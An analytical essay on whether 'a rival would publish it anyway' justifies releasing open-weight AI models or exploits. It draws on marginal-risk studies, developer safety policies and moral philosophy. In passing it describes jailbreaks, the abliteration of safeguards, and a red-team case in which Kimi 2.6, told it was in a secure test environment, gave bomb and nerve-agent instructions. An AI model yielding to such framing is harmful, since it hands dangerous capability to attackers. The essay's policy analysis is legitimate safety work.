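*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. Using other data, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% that same year. On either estimate, a researcher who published an exploit because they expected someone else to find the flaw within a year would usually have been wrong about that.

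AI has probably raised those rates a good deal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If attackers have similar tools, a flaw one person has found is much less likely to stay secret.

A release can also spare people the work and expense of developing the capability themselves. Someone who downloads a working exploit may only have to run it, rather than write the code from a description of the flaw. Publishing an AI model's weights spares people even more, because they don't have to pay to train the model.

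### Which safeguards come with it

Two models can be similarly capable but differ greatly in what they will help a stranger do. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit, then tested it on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on these tasks and refused none of them. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

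A US government test qualifies this result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). CAISI also gave it ten tasks that each required building an exploit for a real flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it never refused. These results are probably compatible, because GLM-5.2 seems to refuse users who state a malicious purpose, and an attacker doesn't have to state one.

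Both tests covered the model as Z.ai published it, and CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. One common method is abliteration, which alters the weights so the model stops refusing requests. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, appeared after its release. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, brings up more than 8,000 listings.

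Those counts are a poor measure of harm, because many people want a model without refusals for harmless reasons, and a listing may have hardly any users. But the counts show that a would-be attacker doesn't have to know how to remove the safeguards, because somebody else has usually done it and posted the result.

Even if the company is right about its rival, its release adds more harm when the rival's model would have had better safeguards. Suppose the rival would have removed the most dangerous material from its training data, so that people could do only half as much harm with its model. Without the company's release, the expected harm is then 0.8 × 4.5 × 50, or 180 units. With the release it is still 500, because the company's more dangerous model remains available after the rival's appears. The release therefore adds 320 units instead of 140. A developer who says "someone else would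 have published it" should ask whether the other version would have been as easy to misuse.

### Noticing misuse and taking a release back

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the harm that people attribute to open models would therefore happen without them, and an estimate of the harm that releasing them adds has to exclude it.

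The difference is that xAI and Google can respond to a weakness by changing the models on their servers, which fixes it for everyone who uses them there. Moonshot AI has less control over Kimi 2.6, an older relative of its Kimi K3. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past that model's restrictions, partly by telling it that it was running in a secure test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. According to CBS, Mindgard had told Moonshot and heard nothing back. A prompt reply would have had only a limited effect, because Moonshot can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

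The example also shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. Suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers, with safeguards so poor that people misuse it as much as they would a public one. After a year the company notices and shuts the model down. If the rival has published in the meantime, the shutdown achieves nothing, and the company has added 50 units. If nobody has published, the company has added 100 units instead of 500. The expected total is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100, or 60 units, compared with 140 for a release that it can't take back.

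The whole saving of 80 units comes from the case in which no rival publishes, so being able to withdraw a model is most valuable when the prediction behind the inevitability argument is wrong. A developer therefore needs more confidence in that prediction to publish weights than to open a service it can close.

Because a release can't be undone, waiting also becomes more attractive. A company that holds back in June can still publish in December. If the company in the example waits and the rival does publish an equal model, the company can follow at once and add nothing to the harm. Step 3 would then be true of its release. The company may lose customers and prestige by waiting, and its users lose six months of whatever good the model would have done.

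Z.ai took a small step in this direction with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For that reason, it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, and give access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Though short, the delay shows that a developer that is going to publish can still choose the date and who gets access first.

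### Evidence that the effect may be small

Missing safeguards matter little if a model can't do much harm. In July 2026, American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that require turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average. On this evidence, publishing Kimi K3 gave attackers much less help than people alarmed about open models would expect.

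Such reassurance can go out of date within weeks. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. The tests differ, so this score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would have succeeded where Kimi K3 failed. But Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so independent confirmation would be welcome. They acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

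In biology, the best evidence for a small effect comes from a randomised trial. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

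This result deserves a lot of weight because the researchers measured what people did at a laboratory bench, whereas most other tests measure how well a model answers questions. It suggests that in 2025 the hard part for a beginner was practical skill, which text does little to supply. But fewer than ten people in the two groups combined finished the sequence, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance of success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it).

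The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. No comparable trial has tested the 2026 models, so the result can't show that publishing one of them would be safe.

### A guess of 100,000 deaths a year

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm is *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post about models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The author guesses that releasing such models with open weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation.

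Most of the figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. The author puts the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and supposes that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with the same toll would take an increase of about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. Allowing for some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19 would also raise the figure, and the author stresses that the worst cases dominate the risk. But the post doesn't include the rest of the calculation.

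Nobody knows how many people would both want to start a pandemic and be competent enough to try with a model's help, which is the most important input. One reader objected that terrorists could already do far more damage by simpler means and mostly don't. The author replied that very few attempts would be enough for probabilities this low. Another reader thought 0.1% was too small. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain but, as far as they know, similar to what experts in the field believe.

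The figure also depends on how well the world defends itself. The author thinks strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, and developers could perhaps cut it by a factor of two or three by leaving dangerous virology out of the training data. The author also thinks such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they would help outside researchers work on the danger of losing control of much more powerful AI, but declines to campaign for them because of the deaths they would cause.

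The post's figure of 100,000 compares a world where such models are released with one where nobody releases them and closed models have good safeguards. It therefore measures the harm from the whole industry's releases, and when people quote it against a particular company, they leave out that the company's share depends on its rivals. If a rival were certain to publish an equal model six months later, one release would add half a year of harm, or 50,000 expected deaths. With the odds in the invented example, it would add 1.4 years of harm over the five years, or 140,000 expected deaths. Both results are only as reliable as the guess they start from, but neither is close to zero.

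## How AI developers compare a release with what already exists

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can't fill in the added-harm formula with much confidence, because nobody knows how many people would misuse the model or when a rival will publish. In practice, developers ask the easier question of how much more someone could do with the model than with existing tools. The risk a release adds beyond the risk from those tools is called its marginal risk.

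In AI, step 3 of the inevitability argument is usually a claim about marginal risk. A developer who finds that this risk is small can say, without predicting what rivals will do, that the release makes little difference. That makes it a better argument than "someone else would soon have published it", but it can only defend models that are hardly more dangerous than what is already public.

### The procedure

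Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. The 25 researchers included people from Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They thought that people on different sides of the debate were often answering different questions. One researcher would show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information was on the internet. The procedure has six steps:

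1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

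Kapoor and colleagues applied this comparison to fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler machine learning to make more than 100,000 of them. Websites could take the images down, and a non-profit coordinated the removals. With open image models, someone could tune a model to produce images of one person and then pass it to others who had no special skill. It was too late to contain the models because they could run on a laptop, though the authorities could still act against the tuned versions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open image models was considerable.

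The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but look much weaker now that an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks. Anyone who cites the 2024 finding to defend a 2026 model should go through the steps again.

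Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. Readers can easily forget this and treat a lack of evidence that a release adds risk as evidence that it adds none. Kapoor and colleagues warned that the procedure can't settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

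The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. Its evidence was mixed. Chatbots from 2023 had not made information about biological weapons noticeably easier to find than it was with the internet alone, but open image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented.

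A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was less favorable to marginal risk, calling it "one approach" and stressing how hard it is to estimate the effects a system will have once people are using it. The report also advised developers to test open models under harsher conditions than closed ones, to allow for attackers who remove the safeguards.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI had already attempted a test of that kind. In August 2025 it published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers of open models had usually reported only how often the published version refused harmful requests. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead modified the larger model as an attacker might. They trained it further until it almost never refused, and then trained versions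 to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure computing budget but couldn't have built such a model from scratch.

They compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and the results in both fields with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

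| Test | gpt-oss after the extra training, compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
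| Working out what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

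Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This conclusion is more convincing because the researchers gave the extra training only to their own model, gpt-oss, and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. If they had given every model the same training, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller.

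Other features make it less so. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it compared the model with open-weight models only on biology, so its case on hacking depended on the model being weak rather than on others being equally strong. gpt-oss also had its clearest lead on the test about unpublished laboratory procedures, which PhD biologists had written to capture the practical details of bench work. The randomised trial suggests that practical skill was what beginners lacked in 2025, so a lead on that test may matter more than a draw on the others. Still, even with the extra training, the model fell well short of human experts at this kind of task.

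Besides measuring marginal risk, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a standard that doesn't depend on what other companies have published. They believed the added risk was small both because the model wasn't very capable and because similar ones were already available. If gpt-oss had been far above "High", a small lead over DeepSeek would have been a much weaker reason to publish it.

### Inkling and the state of the defences

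Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. In its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offered. Uplift here means extra help to someone trying to do harm.

Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company said it had run its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, given four outside organisations early access, and studied what the model could do after further training. It also recognised that a model can add risk without being more capable than others. Inkling accepts images and sound as well as text and is easy to customise, so the company considered whether these features would make existing harmful abilities easier to use.

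The general test scores support the claim that Inkling wasn't ahead of its rivals. On a test of command-line work, for example, it scored 63.8%, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the safety section of the model card gives conclusions without the scores behind them, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

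Thinking Machines Lab also considers whether the surrounding defences are ready, which marginal risk leaves out. Organisations need to be able to patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers need time with capable models to build better defences. The company therefore proposes releasing models in stages, such as monitored access through its own servers and early access for vetted defenders, and widening access only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish once defences have improved.

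Asking about defences is an improvement, because a release can be dangerous even if it adds only a little to a risk that defenders are already failing to handle. But the company based its decision about Inkling mainly on whether the model added to the risk from existing open-weight models. The question about defences will matter more when the company has a model that is ahead of the others, and it hasn't explained how ready defences would need to be.

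### Which baseline

Marginal risk is always relative to a baseline, and people who use the term don't all use the same one. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including existing technology, closed models and hypothetical alternatives such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both put the most emphasis on comparisons with open-weight models that were already public.

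The choice of baseline can greatly change how much harm a release appears to add. Suppose misuse would cause 40 units of harm a year if nobody had ever published the weights of a capable model, and causes 100 with the models that are public today. A company's new model would raise that to 105, but the company expects a rival to publish a model next year that would raise it to 110 whether or not the company releases its own.

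The new model adds 5 units a year compared with today's models, and nothing compared with the models the company expects next year. The new model and its predecessors together add 65 compared with a world without capable open-weight models.

For a single company deciding what to do this month, today's models are the best baseline, since the company can't undo what others have published. Using expected models as the baseline brings back all the uncertainty of step 2 and also lets two companies excuse each other. If each expects the other to publish, each will find that its own release adds nothing, and harm will rise even though neither company's test predicted it. A government deciding whether to allow such releases needs to compare a world with them to one without them. It would be unfair to blame one company for all 65 units, but the company shouldn't present its own 5 units to a legislator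 as the effect of the whole practice.

Including a company's own earlier models in the baseline further complicates the comparison. If a company published a dangerous model last year and finds that this year's model is only slightly more dangerous, the comparison may be accurate, but the company is responsible for some of the existing risk that makes the new model look harmless.

### "People can already do that"

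Some people in online forums object that a harm already being possible on a small scale doesn't make it acceptable to enable it on a large scale. A skilled impersonator can already fake a voice on the telephone, but that would be a bad reason to give every fraudster a program that does it in seconds.

The objection is correct, but it applies to careless uses of marginal risk. Someone who follows Kapoor and colleagues' procedure should notice a change of scale. They did so with fake sexual images, where they found a considerable added risk even though Photoshop already existed.

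Percentages can also hide the scale of a harm. Suppose 50,000 people a year fall victim to a type of fraud and a release would add 500 more. The developer could truthfully say that the release raises the risk by 1%, which sounds negligible. If the fraud had only 1,000 victims a year, the same 500 people would be a 50% increase. Anyone reassured by the 1% is under Glover's size illusion, so developers should estimate the number of extra victims as well as the percentage.

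Defenders of marginal risk reply that without a baseline, every useful tool would fail a safety test, since a chemistry textbook can help a poisoner and a search engine can help a stalker. No capable model would pass if its developer had to show that nobody could do harm with it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar point, that attention to marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger.

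This reply seems right, but it only shows that developers need some baseline. It would be absurd to object to a model for providing information that anyone could already find in a minute. Developers still don't have to use a baseline that rises every time somebody publishes a more dangerous model.

### How small steps add up

A baseline of "whatever is public now" rises with each release that adds risk. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% above the current level, and each new model raises it by exactly 5%. After ten releases, all of which passed the test, the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times what it was at the start. After twenty, it has more than doubled.

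The 2025 edition called this a "boiling frog" scenario and said that companies or regulators should first set a stable level of risk they will tolerate. In the example, a limit of 10% above the starting level would block the second release, since two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that developers using their method should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release being a clear jump.

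Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several percentage points wide, so researchers could easily have missed a small real increase. If developers treat "no clear difference" as "no difference", a long series of small increases may never show up in anyone's results.

The baseline can also change quickly. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models in the summer of 2025. Eleven months later, a model card compared Inkling's general abilities with those of five open-weight models, none of which had been in OpenAI's comparison. A model that would have stood out in 2025 could look ordinary by then.

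The example shows that a developer can't infer from a series of passed tests that the total risk is acceptable, so someone has to check the total as well. It doesn't show that the danger is growing at any particular rate. The 5% is invented, a higher test score may not lead to more attacks, and society can get better at defending itself. If software companies patch flaws faster, the same model will do less harm next year than it would today.

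### Rules that loosen when rivals go ahead

A fixed limit solves the problem of small steps only if other developers keep to it. Once a rival has published a model above the limit, a company that still holds back loses customers and may prevent very little harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules both make allowances for their rivals' conduct, although these rules cover closed models as well as open ones.

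Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version that April, adds that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

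The conditions make the clause more defensible than simply appealing to what others are doing. OpenAI can't invoke it merely because it expects a rival to act, and the public would know if OpenAI invoked it. If every company had the same clause and kept to it, two careful companies couldn't lower each other's standards, because neither could loosen its rules until the other already had. But one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. The check on overall risk also has the weaknesses of any marginal test. If OpenAI loosened its rules slightly after each careless release by a rival, it could find each time that the overall risk had barely changed.

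OpenAI may revise or remove the clause. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, do not include a new version.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause does achieve less when someone else is about to build the same thing, but this rule is closer to the inevitability argument than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to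 confirm that a rival has already released something dangerous. On Semafor's account, Anthropic only has to judge that a rival is close behind.

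## If the harm would have happened anyway, was the act still wrong?

Suppose step 3 is true of some release, so that the same people would have suffered the same harm if the releaser had held back. The boldest version of step 4 then implies that the release wasn't wrong, which would give the releaser a justification and not just an excuse. Philosophers have argued about this version since the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons and killing.

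### George, Jim and the jellybeans

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, another chemist will take it and do the work with far more zeal. Williams also imagined a traveller, Jim, who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other. If he refuses, they will shoot all twenty.

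Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments. He thought the utilitarians were probably right about Jim. His complaint, as MacAskill notes in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), was that they reach this answer too easily and can't explain why Jim should feel torn.

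Neither case quite tests step 4, because both men can improve the outcome by taking part. George can slow the weapons research, and Jim can save nineteen lives. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a variant by the philosopher Victor Tadros that removes the benefit. The soldier now plans to kill only one villager. If Jim kills the man instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is "surely wrong for Jim to kill" him.

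Christensen also changes the story in the other direction. The soldier offers to spare all his prisoners if Jim kills someone in a neighbouring village, whom the soldier did not intend to kill. Many people who would let Jim shoot one of the twenty would forbid this, although one person dies in either case. So it does seem to matter that Jim's victim would have died anyway. But the jellybean case suggests that Jim also needs a good reason to be the one who kills, and saving nineteen lives is a much better reason than getting some sweets.

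### What Glover counts as a difference

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, points out that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so if "someone else will do it" were a good defence, it would excuse almost any evil act. Glover still thought that people who, like him, judge acts by their total consequences would find the argument very difficult to answer.

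He answers by looking harder at the side effects. In his example of the chemical weapons laboratory, refusing the job can make a difference even if the other applicant would have done identical work. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicant might not have done, caring less about usefulness. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

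Glover also counts the effects on the scientist. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he has to deceive his employers constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may come to feel disgusted with himself, however good his reasons, and Glover thinks people generally need some self-respect to behave morally.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, others lose confidence in it, so even fewer buy it. Releases could work similarly. If three companies have held back a kind of model and one of them releases its model, the other two lose a reason to wait, and any of their staff who want to wait will find it harder to argue for waiting.

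Glover rejects the more familiar reply to "it makes no difference if I do it", which is "what if everyone did it?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to include the relevant circumstances. The scientist should ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally able person would otherwise take it, and the answer will be the same as for his single act. Leaving out what other people will really do can lead to disaster. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country did so may end up as the only one without weapons.

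Glover admits that the side effects won't always count against taking part. He imagines an obscure scientist whom nobody would imitate, with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. For this man, the consequences may favour taking the weapons job.

Many people would still want Jim to refuse. Glover names their principle after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it, but he thinks it relies on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and letting it happen. It can also be self-indulgent, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong. For example, if Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen villagers die who could have lived.

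The charge of self-indulgence is much weaker when refusing leaves no one else worse off. If the same weapon would appear on the same day either way, a chemist who declines to build it avoids taking part, and any loss falls mainly on her. So a consequentialist has little reason to object to her refusal in the case step 4 describes, where the act makes no difference.

### The inconsequence argument in arms sales

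In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against peaceful protesters. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the origin of the gas a rather immaterial point, since the police "could buy CS gas from the US". Christensen calls this kind of reasoning the inconsequence argument, according to which selling weapons to an oppressive government can be permissible because its victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale.

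A seller who makes this argument after the sale claims that it made no difference and was therefore permissible, while one who makes it beforehand claims that, given the available evidence, the sale probably won't make a difference.

Christensen uses two invented cases to show what is wrong with the retrospective form. In *Evidence*, a seller sees strong evidence that no other supplier is offering the same weapons in the same quantities or at the same price, and sells anyway. It later turns out that other suppliers were doing so all along. In *Ignorance*, the evidence correctly suggests that the sale will make no difference, but the official who approves the sale never looks at it.

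Something was wrong with both decisions, even though neither sale changed anything. Weapons are made to affect other people, and buyers usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over another. Christensen therefore thinks officials should presume that a sale to an oppressive government will do serious harm until they have checked the particular case.

*What We Together Do*, a rough draft by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), gives an example of why the evidence matters more than how things turn out. Floodwater is rising around ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine in either case. The first two would each save five men on average, so the rescuers ought to close the third, even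 though one of the others would certainly save all ten.

A developer who withholds a model because a rival might not publish one is making the same kind of choice. If the rival publishes an equivalent model that same day, withholding prevented nothing, but it may still have been the right decision.

The argument is harder to use before a sale than politicians tend to admit. According to Christensen, a seller would have to know which weapons the buyer wants and when, how much the other suppliers can deliver, what they charge and whether their governments might block the sale. In 2015 the British government gave a company an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and similar equipment. Because the licence set no limit, the government didn't know how much it had allowed the company to sell, so it couldn't claim to know that the sales would make no difference.

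In an earlier paper, *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen adds that competition between sellers lowers prices, so the government can buy more weapons, and that a country that sells gives up its chance to persuade others not to sell. These are all reasons to doubt step 3. Christensen also wanted a reply that would work even if step 3 were true and that a consequentialist could accept.

In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen bases his reply on what he calls expressed harms. When a foreign government offers weapons to a regime that tortures people, the victims can reasonably conclude that the foreign government doesn't care what happens to them. That insult makes their lives worse even if the regime gets no more weapons than it would have otherwise, and it doesn't depend on what the seller thinks. Christensen compares the seller to an employer who turns down a black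 applicant because someone else is better qualified, but behaves in a way that leads the applicant to suspect racism. The applicant has good reason to feel insulted whatever the employer meant.

An arms sale by one country usually replaces a sale by another, but several countries can make offers at the same time. Britain, for example, holds an arms fair in London every two years and has invited officials from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. An American invitation doesn't replace a British one, so each invitation adds a further insult.

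An exporter might try to avoid the insult by selling in secret. Christensen replies that the arms trade needs more openness for other reasons, such as preventing corruption. This seems right, but expressed harms are probably small compared with the harm the regime does with the weapons. Christensen says that these harms don't settle the matter and that a consequentialist must weigh them against any good a sale does.

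He also sketches a non-consequentialist objection that the seller exploits the victims' plight. A funeral director also profits from death, but does so by helping the bereaved. An arms dealer who relies on the inconsequence argument profits by helping to create the victims' plight, and treats the fact that others would do the same as an opportunity.

### From a sale to a public release

Unlike an arms export, a public release has no known, chosen buyer, but Christensen's points about evidence still apply in full. A developer who learns only after publishing that a rival had an equal model ready is in the same position as the seller in *Evidence*, and can't cite the rival's model to defend the original decision.

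The idea that one supplier replaces another applies less well to published models. A police force that has bought all the tear gas it wants from Britain has no need to buy more from America. But after one company publishes a model, a rival can still publish its own, and people can download both. The rival's model may have different strengths, making the two together more useful to attackers than either alone.

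The comparison with Jim and the jellybeans is weak for arms exporters and for most releasers. Jim intends to kill, because that is how he earns the jellybeans. Christensen points out that if rebels destroyed a shipment of weapons soon after it arrived, the exporter's plan to make money would still have succeeded. Similarly, a company that publishes an AI model would lose nothing if every would-be attacker failed to get it running. Such exporters and releasers foresee harm but don't intend it, which most non-consequentialists consider less bad.

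The exploitation objection fits someone who sells an exploit to a criminal gang, because the seller's profit comes from the gang's victims. It fits an open-weight developer less well, because any customers and prestige it gains come mostly from people who use the model harmlessly.

Expressed harms mostly depend on an identifiable victim. People who will one day suffer from the misuse of a general-purpose model don't yet know it, so they have little reason to feel insulted when a company publishes the model. But if someone posted a model tuned to make fake sexual images of one particular woman, she could see that this person didn't care what happened to her. Posting a second such model would insult her again, even if it didn't let people do anything new.

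### Harming people together

Parfit once had a more direct way to condemn acts that make no difference on their own. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal. Each gunman can truthfully claim that the victim would have died without his shot, so if only the effects of single acts matter, neither did anything wrong. Parfit thought this absurd and proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

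Parfit then needed a rule for who belongs to the group, since the victim would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently. His rule picks out the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. X and Y are enough, so Astaire is not a member.

Parfit's principle applies well to a case of overdetermination in which two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day. If a criminal could have used either model for the same attack, each company can claim that its release made no difference. Under the principle, they can't both escape blame that way, because together they made the attack possible.

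The inevitability argument is usually about preemption, in which one company publishes while a rival stands ready to. The principle seems to fail here because the rival published nothing, so there is only one harmful act. People would have escaped the harm if neither company had been willing to publish, but including the rival in the group for that reason would mean blaming it for a harm because of what it would have done. The philosopher Björn Petersson notes that whether an act belongs to the set must depend on something other than the difference it makes, such as its relation to the other acts or a causal feature it shares with them. A release that never happened is a poor candidate on either account.

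Parfit also considers a case in which a rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm, and someone else will certainly save J if the rescuer doesn't. He thinks the rescuer should save K's arm, since J will live either way. If she saves J instead, he thinks she gives J no benefit. By the same reasoning, someone who releases a dangerous capability, acting alone, harms nobody if a rival would reliably have released it anyway.

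Under Parfit's principle, a company that publishes a dangerous file may therefore do wrong if its rival publishes too, but not if the rival was certain to publish and cancelled only because the company published first. The company may not know which will happen when it uploads the file, so it's hard to believe that its decision is wrong in only one of these cases.

In the 1988 draft, Parfit gave up the appeal to sets of acts. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that consequentialists never need that appeal. He suggested instead that two people might each act rightly, given what the other does, and still act wrongly together because they could have jointly produced a better outcome. He added that only individuals can deserve blame. On that view, two companies that publish the same dangerous model could together have done wrong without either deserving blame.

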